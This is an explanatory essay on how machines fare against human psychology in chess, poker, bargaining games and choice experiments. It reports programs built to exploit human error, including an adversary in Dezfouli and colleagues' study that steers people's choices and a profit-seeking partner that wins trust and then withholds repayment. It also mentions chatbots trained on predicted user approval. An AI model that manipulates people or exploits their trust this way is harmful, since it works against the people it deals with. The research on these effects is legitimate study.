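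They compared positions with the same evaluation for a given player, some with that player to move and others with the opponent to move. Although the evaluation already accounts for whose turn it is, human players scored 2 to 3 per cent less when it was their own. The effect was nearly absent in games between engines.

Regan and colleagues attribute the difference to blunders. The player to move has the first chance to make one, and most blunders turn an unclear game into a lost one. Large mistakes occurred on nearly 4 per cent of moves, often enough to account for the effect. Engines rarely make such mistakes, so having to move puts them at almost no disadvantage.

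This finding reflects proneness to error, not emotion, because a calm player who overlooks a knight loses as many points as a frightened player who panics. The data also include no games between humans and engines, so they cannot show that people blunder more often against engines. If fear of a superior opponent caused the effect, the effect should be larger against opponents with much higher ratings, but a gap of 150 rating points in either direction changed it little.

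They also found that players made notably larger errors when they were ahead of higher-rated opponents. This looks more like nerves, perhaps at the prospect of an upset. But these players also tended to be weaker, and weaker players make larger errors anyway.

### Fatigue on one side

Fatigue could put a person at a disadvantage against a machine even if they feel no fear and lose no confidence, because a human opponent would tire too and a machine does not. To measure this, a researcher would need to follow the same players through long matches against humans and machines of equal strength and see whether their results decline more steeply against the machines.

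In his 2002 match against a computer, Kramnik scored three points from the first four games and only one from the last four. He could have drawn Game 5 with best play, but this meant defending for hours against what ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002) called an "untiring opponent". With 15 minutes left for six moves, he played a queen move he had rejected earlier, having forgotten why it lost, and saw the mistake immediately.

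However, Kramnik had just had two rest days. The Fritz team had used the break to study its program's weaknesses. Kramnik had been winning in simplified positions, so from then on the team chose openings that kept the queens on the board. ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002) describes this change, which explains at least part of the turnaround. After losing Games 5 and 6, Kramnik settled for short draws in the last two. He may have lost confidence, or correctly judged that he was no longer at his best.

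His most famous mistake is even harder to blame on fatigue. In Game 2 of the 2006 match, he made a queen move that let Deep Fritz checkmate him on the next move. He had half an hour left on his clock, and the game would otherwise have been a draw, according to ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006). He made the move calmly and picked up his cup to leave the stage. At the press conference he said that he had felt well and was not tired, and called the mistake "some kind of blackout".

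The chess trainer and editor Alexander Roshal attributed Kramnik's oversight to perception. In the final position, a knight on an unusual square protected the white queen as it gave mate. Strong players spot familiar mating patterns almost instantly, Roshal said, but this one is so rare that Kramnik did not recognise it. ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006) reports that a grandmaster commenting on the game also missed it and began discussing White's other options. The commentator was not playing a machine and had nothing at stake, which makes Roshal's explanation more plausible than nerves or exhaustion. This comparison rests on only one person, but few of these matches provide any comparison at all.

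### Losing motivation against a superior rival

Discouragement is easier to study in a laboratory, because an experimenter can set the rival's speed while keeping the reward for effort the same. In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (2019), Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had 60 people compete with a robot arm for money. The person and the robot each counted the Gs in strings of 20 characters and placed a block in a bin marked with the answer. Each person played ten two-minute rounds, and the robot's speed and the prize, which was at most $3.80, changed at random between rounds.

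A lottery decided who won the prize. The person's chance of winning was 50 per cent, plus one percentage point for every string they were ahead of the robot or minus one for every string they were behind. Someone who solved 20 strings had a 65 per cent chance against a robot that solved 5, and a 25 per cent chance against one that solved 45. In both cases, solving one more string added one percentage point, so a person who cared only about expected winnings and effort had no reason to slow down when the robot was fast.

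People slowed down slightly when the robot scored higher. Raising its score from 5 to 45 lowered the human score by an average of 1.72 strings, or 8.4 per cent. Over the same range, people's confidence in their own ability fell by almost one point on a seven-point scale, although the task never changed. Confidence still fell when Kshirsagar and colleagues controlled for the person's own score.

They had predicted the discouragement from a theory of disappointment. The theory assumes that people compare what they get with what they expected, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. If p is the chance of winning a prize of value v, and C is the cost of the effort, a person's satisfaction is

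U = −C + pv + p(1−p)v − λ(1−p)pv.

Here λ is the weight of losses relative to gains, and is unrelated to the λ in the gate game. The third term is the pleasure of winning when one might have lost, and the last is the pain of losing when one might have won. If losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the formula simplifies to U = p²v − C, and a small increase in p adds 2pv times that increase. For a $2 prize, one more string then feels worth 2.6 cents to someone with a 65 per cent chance but only 1 cent to someone with a 25 per cent chance, although its cash value is 2 cents in both cases. When the robot is fast, people expect to lose and have less disappointment to avoid, so they try less hard.

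This formula does not depend on the rival being a machine. The experiment followed an earlier one by the economists Gill and Prowse, in which people competed with other people. Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that people's scores fell by an average of 0.045 points for each point their human rival scored, almost the same as the 0.043 for a robot rival. The tasks differed and the human estimate is imprecise, but the results do not suggest that a fast robot is more discouraging than a fast person.

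A follow-up experiment shows that a robot's effect on people also depends on how they earn their money. In *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) gave 60 new participants the same task, but the robot's score now increased the person's chance of winning. A fast robot no longer discouraged people. Its estimated effect was slightly positive, but too imprecise to show that it encouraged anyone. If watching a fast robot arm sort blocks were demoralising in itself, people should have slowed down here too. The fast robot also did much less damage to people's confidence when it was earning them money.

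Neither robot experiment had a human comparison group. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019) included one in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* and found that people who completed a task in sequence with robots performed worse than those who worked with other people for the same financial incentives. Their participants shared a task and did not compete, so the result does not show that a robot rival intimidates people. Those working with robots may have performed worse because they had no human colleague to let down.

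The most recent estimate of motivation in competitive games comes from Ito's review, which found that across eight studies, people were 0.44 standard deviations more motivated against a human opponent than against a computer. The average person facing a human was therefore more motivated than roughly two-thirds of those facing a computer. The studies measured motivation with questionnaires or by whether people chose to play again, so they do not show how much worse anyone played.

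Ten of the review's 20 studies, however, used a method that could measure the psychological disadvantage directly. A computer controlled the opponent in every condition, but the researchers told some participants that it was a human. The same method would work with chess players if researchers also recorded the quality of their moves.

Top players may respond differently from people in a laboratory. Topalov thought that some of them prepared less seriously for one-off matches against computers, which would lower their results even if they felt no fear. Lee Sedol lost the first three games against AlphaGo, and therefore the match, but won the fourth. He had evidently not given up, though it may have helped that the match was already decided.

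### How much a psychological handicap costs

The effect of a handicap on results depends on how strong the machine is. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, numbers that run from about 1200 to 1800 for regular club players and up to about 2800 for the best in the world. The difference between two ratings predicts a player's expected score, which is the average number of points per game:

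E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If the two are equal, d is zero and E is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. Suppose that facing a machine makes a person play as if their rating were 100 points lower. Then d is −100, 10^0.25 is about 1.78, and E is 1/2.78, or 36 per cent.

The same handicap lowers the expected score, E, by far fewer percentage points when the person is already much weaker. At 800 points behind, E is 1/(1 + 10²), or 0.99 per cent. Another 100 points lowers it to 0.56 per cent.

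| Human's rating before the handicap | Expected score | After losing 100 more points | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the machine's | 50% | 36% | 14 |
| 200 points lower | 24% | 15.1% | 8.9 |
| 400 points lower | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.8 |
| 800 points lower | 0.99% | 0.56% | 0.43 |

Over a six-game match between equals, the handicap lowers a player's expected score by 0.84 points, close to the one-point margin by which Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A player rated 800 points below the opponent loses only about one extra point every 232 games. Even a much larger handicap could not lower this player's expected score by more than 0.99 percentage points, because a score cannot fall below zero.

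The 100-point handicap is only an illustration, since none of these experiments measured a psychological effect in rating points. The formula is also less reliable for unequal opponents. Regan and colleagues note that weaker players score a few percentage points more than it predicts, so a person 800 points behind may have slightly more to lose than the table shows. The handicap lowers such a player's expected score very little in absolute terms, but the score is already tiny and falls by more than two-fifths, which would matter to someone who hoped only for one draw.

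Engines quickly became too strong for nerves to make much difference to the result. Regan and colleagues estimated from the quality of the moves that the engines in a leading 2013 competition played at a rating of about 3083. A human rated 2800 could expect to score about 16 per cent against such an opponent, or 10 per cent with the handicap. Engines have become much stronger since then, so the handicap now lowers a human's expected score by even less.

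Nerves can therefore decide a contest between a human and a machine of similar strength, but they hardly affect the result once the machine is far stronger. Even Kramnik's worst blunder against Deep Fritz in 2006, overlooking mate, did not decide the match on its own. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, Deep Fritz would still have won by 3½ to 2½.

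## Bargaining and poker against a machine without feelings

Fear and anger can only hurt a chess player's results, because one side's gain is always the other side's loss. But in bargaining, both sides lose if they fail to agree. Someone who will clearly walk away from a bad offer may therefore get a better one, and anger can make people walk away. A machine without emotion lacks this advantage, although its operator may be able to give it a substitute.

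### How anger can pay

Economists study bargaining with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything and the game ends. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1.

Suppose instead that the responder has a temper and angrily rejects any offer under $4. A proposer who knows this offers $4 and keeps $6. Acting on her anger would cost her money, but she never has to, because the proposer anticipates it.

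The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions, as long as the other side knows about it. For example, a house buyer whose bank will lend no more than £300,000 can hold out for that price more convincingly than a rich buyer can. Robert Frank, another economist, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can also work as commitment devices, because an angry person refuses an offer even when they would gain by accepting it. The anger helps only if other people recognise it in advance, so Frank emphasised signs of emotion that are hard to fake.

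### Unfair offers from people and from computers

*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003) compared how people respond to offers from humans and from a computer. Each of 19 responders met ten people, then played one $10 round with each of them and ten with a computer while in a brain scanner. The researchers had in fact scripted every offer, making the supposed human offers identical to the computer's.

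Responders accepted every even split. When offers seemed to come from people, they refused 47 per cent of the $2 offers (18 of 38) and 61 per cent of the $1 offers. They refused the computer's offers significantly less often. The article shows the computer's rates only in a graph, but its test statistics match refusal rates of 16 per cent for $2 offers (6 of 38) and 34 per cent for $1 offers (13 of 38).

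At these rates, a proposer would earn more by using a computer. If responders refuse with probability r, a proposer who tries to keep s dollars expects to earn s(1 − r). Trying to keep $8 therefore earns a person 8 × 20/38, or $4.21, on average, and a computer 8 × 32/38, or $6.74.

| Proposer tries to keep | Expected earnings, person | Expected earnings, computer |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
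| $8 | $4.21 | $6.74 |
| $9 | $3.55 | $5.92 |

Trying to keep $8 earns more on average than an even split only if responders refuse less than 37.5 per cent of the time. A person who makes this offer earns less than they would by splitting evenly, while a computer earns more than it would by splitting evenly and $2.53 more than the person.

A person could close most of that gap by offering $3 instead of $2. Responders accepted the vast majority of $3 offers. If they accepted nine in ten from a person, that person would earn an average of $6.30, 44 cents less than the computer earns by offering $2.

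Anger could have earned the responders more only by making proposers more generous, which it could not do in this experiment because the script fixed the offers in advance. On average, responders took home $1.05 from each $2 offer by a person and $1.68 from each $2 offer by the computer. If people are less inclined to refuse a computer, a company that learns this can have its computer offer them less.

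Later experiments have differed widely in how much more often people refuse offers from humans than from computers. In *Money talks* (2014), people refused 34 per cent of proposals from humans and 18 per cent of those from computers, counting fair and unfair ones together. *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* (2012) reports that people refused unfair offers more often when they came from humans than when they came from computers. But when the researchers reanalysed the data trial by trial, they could not show that this gap was larger for unfair offers than for fair ones.

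*Agency matters!* (2013) found that responders accepted offers from humans and computers at almost the same overall rate, 52 and 53 per cent respectively. Its version of the game had a third player, who received a share but had no say. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) states that the usual pattern of refusals appears only when people think they face a human, but that claim is too strong given these results.

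The gap was also small in *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012), in which a computer sometimes chose the offer instead of the human proposer. Responders refused 33.2 per cent of $8–$2 style splits when the proposer chose freely and 30.5 per cent when the computer chose. On a $10 split, the lower refusal rate would earn the proposer only about 22 cents more on average. This arrangement resembles a company bargaining through software more than a computer playing for nobody does, and the result suggests that people may not forgive a mean offer just because a machine selected it.

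### Anger or punishment

People may refuse a computer's offers less often because those offers make them less angry, or because refusing them punishes nobody. Sanfey and colleagues favoured an emotional explanation. The anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to anger and disgust, was more active when unfair offers came from people than when the same offers came from a computer. Responders with more activity there refused more often. However, the region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so its activity alone does not show that responders were angry.

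*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) tested the two explanations with a variant called the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share. If anger made people refuse whatever the consequences, they should refuse here too. They refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ordinary game but only 6.5 per cent in the variant. The researchers took this as evidence against the commitment account of emotion and for the view that people refuse because they care about how the money is divided.

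This result is evidence against a blind reflex, but anger usually includes a wish to hit back, and people cannot do so in this variant. The researchers accept that emotion could still be the main cause of refusals, for example if people feel it more strongly when they can retaliate. Other experiments also disagree about the size of the effect. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 40 per cent of people refused unfair offers in the impunity game.

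Either explanation would make people less likely to refuse an offer from a computer that keeps no money for anyone. But if they refuse in order to punish, they should become more willing to do so once they know that the computer's winnings go to a company.

### Exploiting a machine that does not get angry

A machine without anger may itself be easy to exploit. If it accepts any offer above zero, a person who knows this can keep $9.99 of the $10 and leave the machine's operator one cent.

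March's *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), later published as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021), reviewed 90 experiments with computer players. It found that people generally behave more selfishly and more rationally towards computers, and often learn to exploit them, even when told little about how the programs work. In experiments where people can contribute to a shared fund, for example, contributions are about 50 per cent lower when the other players are computers. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found across nine experiments that people were less inclined to cooperate with an AI agent than with another person, even when the agent was benevolent.

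The operator can respond by programming a fixed refusal. A machine that rejects every offer under $4 gives a proposer the same reason to offer $4 as the woman with the temper does. It may even be more reliable than she is, because its limit stays the same unless somebody changes it, while anger can give way when enough money is at stake. In *Money talks*, people refused 56 per cent of unfair proposals when the stakes were low but only 38 per cent when they were high.

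March's survey contains evidence that such rules work without emotion behind them. Several experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People cooperated much more with programs that copied their last move, and so punished each betrayal with another, than with programs that cooperated at a fixed rate. March also describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which even the possibility of meeting such a copying program made people more cooperative.

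A fixed refusal has drawbacks. It works only if the other side knows about it and believes the operator will not override it, and an operator about to lose a valuable sale has an obvious reason to give in. The rule also rejects offers from people who cannot pay more. If both sides use machines programmed to accept no less than $6 out of $10, they will never agree. A language model may be less suitable than a simple script, because the other side can try to argue it out of its instructions.

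Operators can also learn from experience where to set the limits. March describes a study by Manistersky and colleagues in which people wrote programs to bargain for them and could revise the programs between rounds. The programs improved and moved closer to the game's equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. So a machine's lack of anger is a serious weakness only if its operator gives it no rule for refusing offers.

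### Tilt

In two-player poker, as in chess, no outcome hurts both players, so anger can't help by making a threat of mutual harm believable. It can still lose a player money by causing "tilt", poker players' word for a spell of bad play that often follows a loss. According to *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?* (2024), the word comes from pinball, where a frustrated player who shook the machine lost the game and saw "tilt" on the screen.

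Poker players may become more aggressive, take more risks and find it hard to stop. *Sleep or Play Online Poker?* lists possible triggers, including a bad hand, intimidation, fatigue and losing a large bet that the player had good odds of winning. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009) found that even experienced players typically became less cautious after a big loss, apparently hoping that lucky cards would win the money back. This change does not require anger, since a calm player may also take risks to break even.

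Tilt passes, and players can learn to notice it and take a break, though experienced players quoted in *Tilt in Online Poker* say ending the session is their only defence. A poker program doesn't tilt, so it plays the hand after a heavy loss exactly as it would have played it before.

### How Libratus played

In January 2017, four professional poker players played 120,000 hands against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. The players, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, all specialized in two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, players hold hidden cards, share others that are face up, and can bet any amount they have.

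Libratus aimed to approximate an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game of this kind, someone who follows such a strategy exactly cannot lose on average over many hands, whatever the opponent does. Suppose, for example, that there is $100 in the pot and Libratus makes a final bet of $100, holding either the best hand or nothing. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one in three of these bets is a bluff, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two-thirds of the time, which averages zero. Folding also gains nothing, so an opponent whose hand beats only a bluff cannot profit by calling more or less often.

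The opponent can still lose by making worse mistakes, such as calling with a hand too weak to beat even the bluff. An equilibrium strategy profits from such mistakes without detecting them, whether they come from anger or ignorance.

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus's strategy was built. Libratus first developed an overall plan by playing a simplified version of the game against itself, treating similar hands and similar bets as the same. For each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and it then chose the alternatives with higher totals more often. In the later betting rounds of a real hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation, fitted to the overall plan so that the opponent would gain as little as possible from the change.

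Each night during the match, Libratus also used a supercomputer to examine the professionals' bet sizes and calculate better replies to some that its plan did not cover. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Sandholm as saying that it patched the three most important holes each time. These repairs strengthened Libratus against any opponent. Some other programs model a particular opponent's mistakes and try to exploit them, but Brown and Sandholm largely avoided this because it creates weaknesses that the opponent can exploit in turn. Their method did not detect or target emotion.

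### What the professionals experienced

Libratus won by $1,766,250 in play money, or about $14.72 a hand, and beat all four players individually. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent. The players split a real prize pool of $200,000 based on how well they did.

Halfway through the match, Kim told Wired, in a remark Nautilus repeats, that he felt as if he were playing a cheat, "like it could see my cards". Unlike Kasparov, who had suspected IBM of actual cheating, Kim added that he was not accusing the program of anything and that it was just that good. Chou called the match the most challenging experience of his life, and Les found the defeat very demoralising, according to Communications of the ACM. But Les also told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Bot makes poker pros fold*, that after Libratus every human opponent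 would seem "like a walk in the park".

Kim came closest to describing tilt. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that, near the end of the match, he said he had played very badly the day before because he was upset and frustrated, and had "made a lot of big mistakes". He recovered some of his losses the next day. Libratus's effect on him was incidental, as were most of Deep Blue's effects on Kasparov.

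His frustration may have added to the margin, but other causes are hard to rule out. After six days the professionals were only $50,000 behind. They then tried reraising every hand, which they would never have done online, and it failed badly. They also lacked the on-screen statistics they normally relied on, and McAulay said that without the numbers they could not tell whether they were being paranoid.

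Libratus led by about $750,000 at the start of the third week, so it won more than half of its final margin in roughly the last six days. Its average winnings rose from $54,000 a day in the first two weeks to about $170,000 a day in that final stretch. Tilt could explain part of the increase, but so could the nightly repairs, luck, or the players' decision to rush through the remaining hands once they had no realistic chance of winning.

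## How a program can aim at human error

Deep Blue and Libratus both looked for moves that would hold up against any strong opponent. A programmer can make an ordinary engine aim at a particular person's mistakes by changing only one thing about how it searches.

### Search with an opponent model

Because an ordinary engine expects the best reply, it chooses the action whose minimum value is highest:

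max over a of [min over b of V(a,b)].

Here a is an action the program can take, b is a possible reply by the opponent, and V(a,b) is the value of the resulting position to the program. In chess, V can be the program's expected score.

An opponent model is a program's estimate of how likely a particular opponent is to make each possible reply. A program that has one can choose the action a that maximises

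Σ_b p(b|a)·V(a,b).

The term p(b|a) is the probability that this opponent answers a with b, and Σ_b means the program multiplies each reply's probability by its value and adds up the results. If the model always gives the best reply a probability of 1, the two methods choose the same action.

Suppose a safe move is worth 0.5 whatever the opponent does, while a trap is worth 0.3 if the opponent finds the best reply and 1.0 if not. An ordinary engine compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays the safe move. A program with an opponent model also plays the safe move if the person has an 80 per cent chance of finding the reply, because the trap is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.44. If time pressure lowers that chance to 60 per cent, the trap is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.58, and the program sets it. The two moves are worth the same when the chance is 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent.

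The position on the board is the same whether or not the person is under pressure. The program accounts for pressure only by lowering the probability that the person will play correctly, so it doesn't need to feel pressure or represent it as fear. The result is the same whether the person is panicking or has too little time to calculate.

A wrong estimate can lose points. If the program assumes 60 per cent when the true chance is 90 per cent, the trap is worth only 0.37, so the program loses 0.13 points on average instead of gaining 0.08. An opponent could deliberately cause this error by working out the defence early and then letting the clock run down. Libratus's designers avoided targeting individual opponents because of this kind of risk.

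A program whose model includes the clock could also choose when to move. IBM's team reportedly arranged the timing of Deep Blue's moves by hand.

### Contempt

In chess programming, "contempt" is a setting that makes an engine play as though its opponent were weaker, so it avoids easy draws and keeps the game complicated. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine usually called Leela, has an elaborate version. Its neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the user enters the difference between the two players' Elo ratings, and the engine adjusts those three chances to match.

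In the formula, this changes V and leaves out p. The engine gives a higher value to positions that a weaker player is likely to lose, without predicting which mistake the opponent will make. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of setting the opponent's rating 400 points below Leela's, and says that the engine then plays more sharply to suit the gap.

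In 2020, the developers had tried a simpler setting that changed only how much a draw was worth, but it had little effect on the openings Leela chose. At high values, the newer setting makes the engine take unjustified risks. For preparing openings, the developers suggest a compromise between the objectively best move and the one most likely to beat a particular opponent.

A rule of thumb accounts for time limits by adding 50 rating points to the players' assumed strength for each doubling of thinking time. A player with an eighth of the usual time would therefore count as 150 points weaker. The user enters this figure once, before the game, so it does not change when one player runs low on time.

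### Giving odds to masters

The hardest practical test of these methods is odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. An engine that assumes perfect replies is of limited use here. If it starts without a queen, every move loses against best play, so it has little basis for choosing between moves. It needs an estimate of which positions people find difficult.

Sadler observes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension. The engine often has to make its position worse, for example by giving up another pawn or two, to have any chance of winning. In the developers' early tests of contempt, Leela played reasonably well even without a rook and a knight, but badly when the missing piece was a bishop.

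They later trained networks for odds games. According to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*, another engine, Komodo Dragon, had set the result to beat in official matches at knight odds. Over three matches against grandmasters, it had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10, a score of one-third.

In 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to beat one of them over 30 consecutive games. The program played without its queen, and its opponents without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, with three minutes a side for the whole game, against opponents who included several international masters and a grandmaster.

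Kaufman then allowed players an extra second per move. International masters, grandmasters and one master of similar online strength played more than 400 games on these terms. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32, and most of the others scored below 30 per cent.

Leela's performance was more than 100 rating points higher without the extra second. Kaufman points out that the comparison is imperfect, because most players had practised at the faster speed before they tried the slower one. Still, he expects the program's results to fall with every minute added. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which leaves about two and a half seconds per move in a three-minute game.

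The conditions also helped the program. Players could draw fairly easily, since Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves when it was far behind, but draws did not help them win the prize. Someone who only wanted to avoid losing would probably have scored better.

A program can beat masters from a position that is lost against correct play, but only through their mistakes. It is uncertain how much of this success comes from aiming at mistakes, because Kaufman did not test the same engine without its special network and settings. Any very strong engine takes advantage of errors after they happen. It also plays on from a position in which many people would have resigned, which Kaufman considers part of the explanation.

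### Predicting human moves

A full opponent model has to supply p, the probability of each reply. The best-known attempt in chess is Maia, a neural network trained on games between people on the website Lichess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes nine versions, each trained on games by players of a different rating, from 1100 to 1900. Each version uses the position and the last six moves by each side to predict what a player of its rating will play.

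Maia does not search ahead. Its designers found that searching made its predictions of human moves worse, which makes sense because search looks for good moves rather than likely ones. Even the worst match of model to player, the 1900 version predicting the moves of players rated 1100, was right 46 per cent of the time. No version of Stockfish or Leela the designers tested did better than that at any level of human skill.

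*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games containing 9.1 billion positions. Its developers also tested it on games between players of different strengths. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25 per cent improvement over Maia from modelling the thinking behind a move.

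A program that is right only about half the time can still exploit human error, because the formula depends on accurate proportions rather than correct individual guesses. If four in ten players of a certain strength overlook a particular defence, a program that has this figure can decide whether the trap is worth setting, even though it cannot predict whether today's opponent will overlook the defence.

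Maia does not set traps on its own. A programmer would have to combine it with a strong engine, using Maia for p and the engine for V. Maia predicts what players of a given strength usually do and uses no separate information about how the opponent feels. Nerves affect its predictions only to the extent that nervous play was already common in the training games.

### An engine with simulated moods

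Resendez Prado (2026), in *Ailed*, describes a chess engine that does represent emotional pressure, but in its own play. A single number stands for its mood, from −100 for extreme stress to +100 for extreme overconfidence. After each move, the program scores its material, the safety of its king, its freedom of movement, its control of the centre and the threats to its pieces. It weights these scores and adds them up, subtracting 50 if its king is in check. If the total is e, the mood moves towards

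100 × tanh(e/50),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In the middle of the game, the mood covers 18 per cent of the remaining distance after each move. For example, losing a knight for nothing in an otherwise balanced position gives an e of −30 and a target of about −54. An engine that was calm before the loss would drop to about −10 after one move, and further if it failed to recover the piece.

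The mood then changes how the engine chooses its moves. A neural network first gives each legal move a probability. At maximum stress, one step of the program replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two moves, at 80 and 20 per cent, this step would change the probabilities to 67 and 33, making the worse move more likely than before.

Resendez Prado ran 12,414 games against Maia-2, set to play at a rating of 1100. Under stress, the engine's score fell from 50.8 to 30.1 per cent, a loss of about 150 rating points by the Elo formula. The fall was nearly automatic because the program makes weak moves more likely when the number is low. The result shows that the mechanism works as intended, but not that people under stress err in the same way. Resendez Prado acknowledges that the study involved no human subjects.

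The engine's mood weakens only its own play. Another program could use a similar number to estimate its human opponent's stress, and treat the opponent as less likely to find the best reply when the number fell. Someone would first have to check that such a number predicts real players' mistakes.

### Learning to steer people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) came closer to testing this idea on people by training programs to push them towards particular choices in three simple tasks.

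The researchers used records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions to train a recurrent neural network to predict each person's choices. This type of network carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. Once trained, it served as a simulated participant.

They then trained a second program, the adversary, against the imitation. The adversary controlled what the imitation saw or earned, and it received a reward whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than volunteers could have supplied.

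Finally, new participants did the tasks online with the adversary in control. In two of the tasks, the imitation network followed each person's choices as they happened and passed an updated summary to the adversary. In the third, the adversary received no information about the individual.

| Task | People behind the imitation | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square, against 50% if people had chosen both equally |
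| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing with a partner, adversary seeking profit | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |
| Investing with a partner, adversary seeking fairness | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayment |

In the first task, people chose the left or right square over and over and earned a cent each time a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not simply make the target square pay more often.

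The adversary worked around this limit by controlling which rewards people saw. It rewarded the target square at the start until the person settled on it. Then it placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it, so they rarely saw them. If the person began choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to try the other square once and go straight back, so the adversary placed a reward there just after they left.

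These tactics depended on a good model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. That adversary steered only 58.1 per cent of choices to the target when tested against the imitation of humans, compared with 76.4 per cent for the adversary designed for humans.

The second task measured self-control. On each of 350 turns a shape appeared, and people had to press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which appeared a tenth of the time. The adversary could change only the order. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the earlier data had more often pressed the key by mistake, but spread them out enough that staying alert for a short stretch would not be sufficient. Errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7, or about 23 per cent. The researchers left out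 anyone who made 32 or more errors, so this result applies to fairly attentive people.

In the third task, a participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to a partner, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was profit, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round.

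The version with the goal of fairness used the same method to even out total earnings. If someone invested 10 units, for example, the program received 30 and returned about a third, leaving both sides with roughly 20.

Of the programs in these experiments, the profit-seeking partner came closest to exploiting a feeling, because it won people's trust and then took advantage of it. Nobody programmed its early generosity, so if trust counts as an emotion, the program learned to exploit one. But the researchers recorded only how much people invested, and a calm investor who expected a generous partner to stay generous would have lost money in the same way.

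Psychology laboratories have trained one program against a model of people's responses. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a chatbot to score well on predicted user approval.

### Later attempts

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-square task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They had launched a competition to see whether mathematical models could steer people better than psychological principles could. One entry, RaCaS, used a rule that its designers wrote by hand after watching colleagues try the task. The colleagues kept saying that they had worked out the logic, so RaCaS rewarded the target square in a regular pattern. The gaps between rewards grew as the person kept choosing that square, and the pattern became less predictable if the person switched.

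The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, RaCaS led people to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. This is close to the neural-network adversary's 70 per cent, although the two did not compete directly. The same team's fixed schedule of rewards, which could not respond to anyone's choices, reached about 64 per cent. Most of the shift away from 50 per cent therefore required no information about the individual.

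Reports conflict on who won. *Behind RaCaS* claims the best result of all the entries, while the organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that a quantitative model was most successful. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math* identifies that model as CATIE, which combines several tendencies in people's choices, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. The competition had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive schedules, so the two claims may refer to different tracks. Ori Plonsky, one of CATIE's designers, also worked on the organisers' study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

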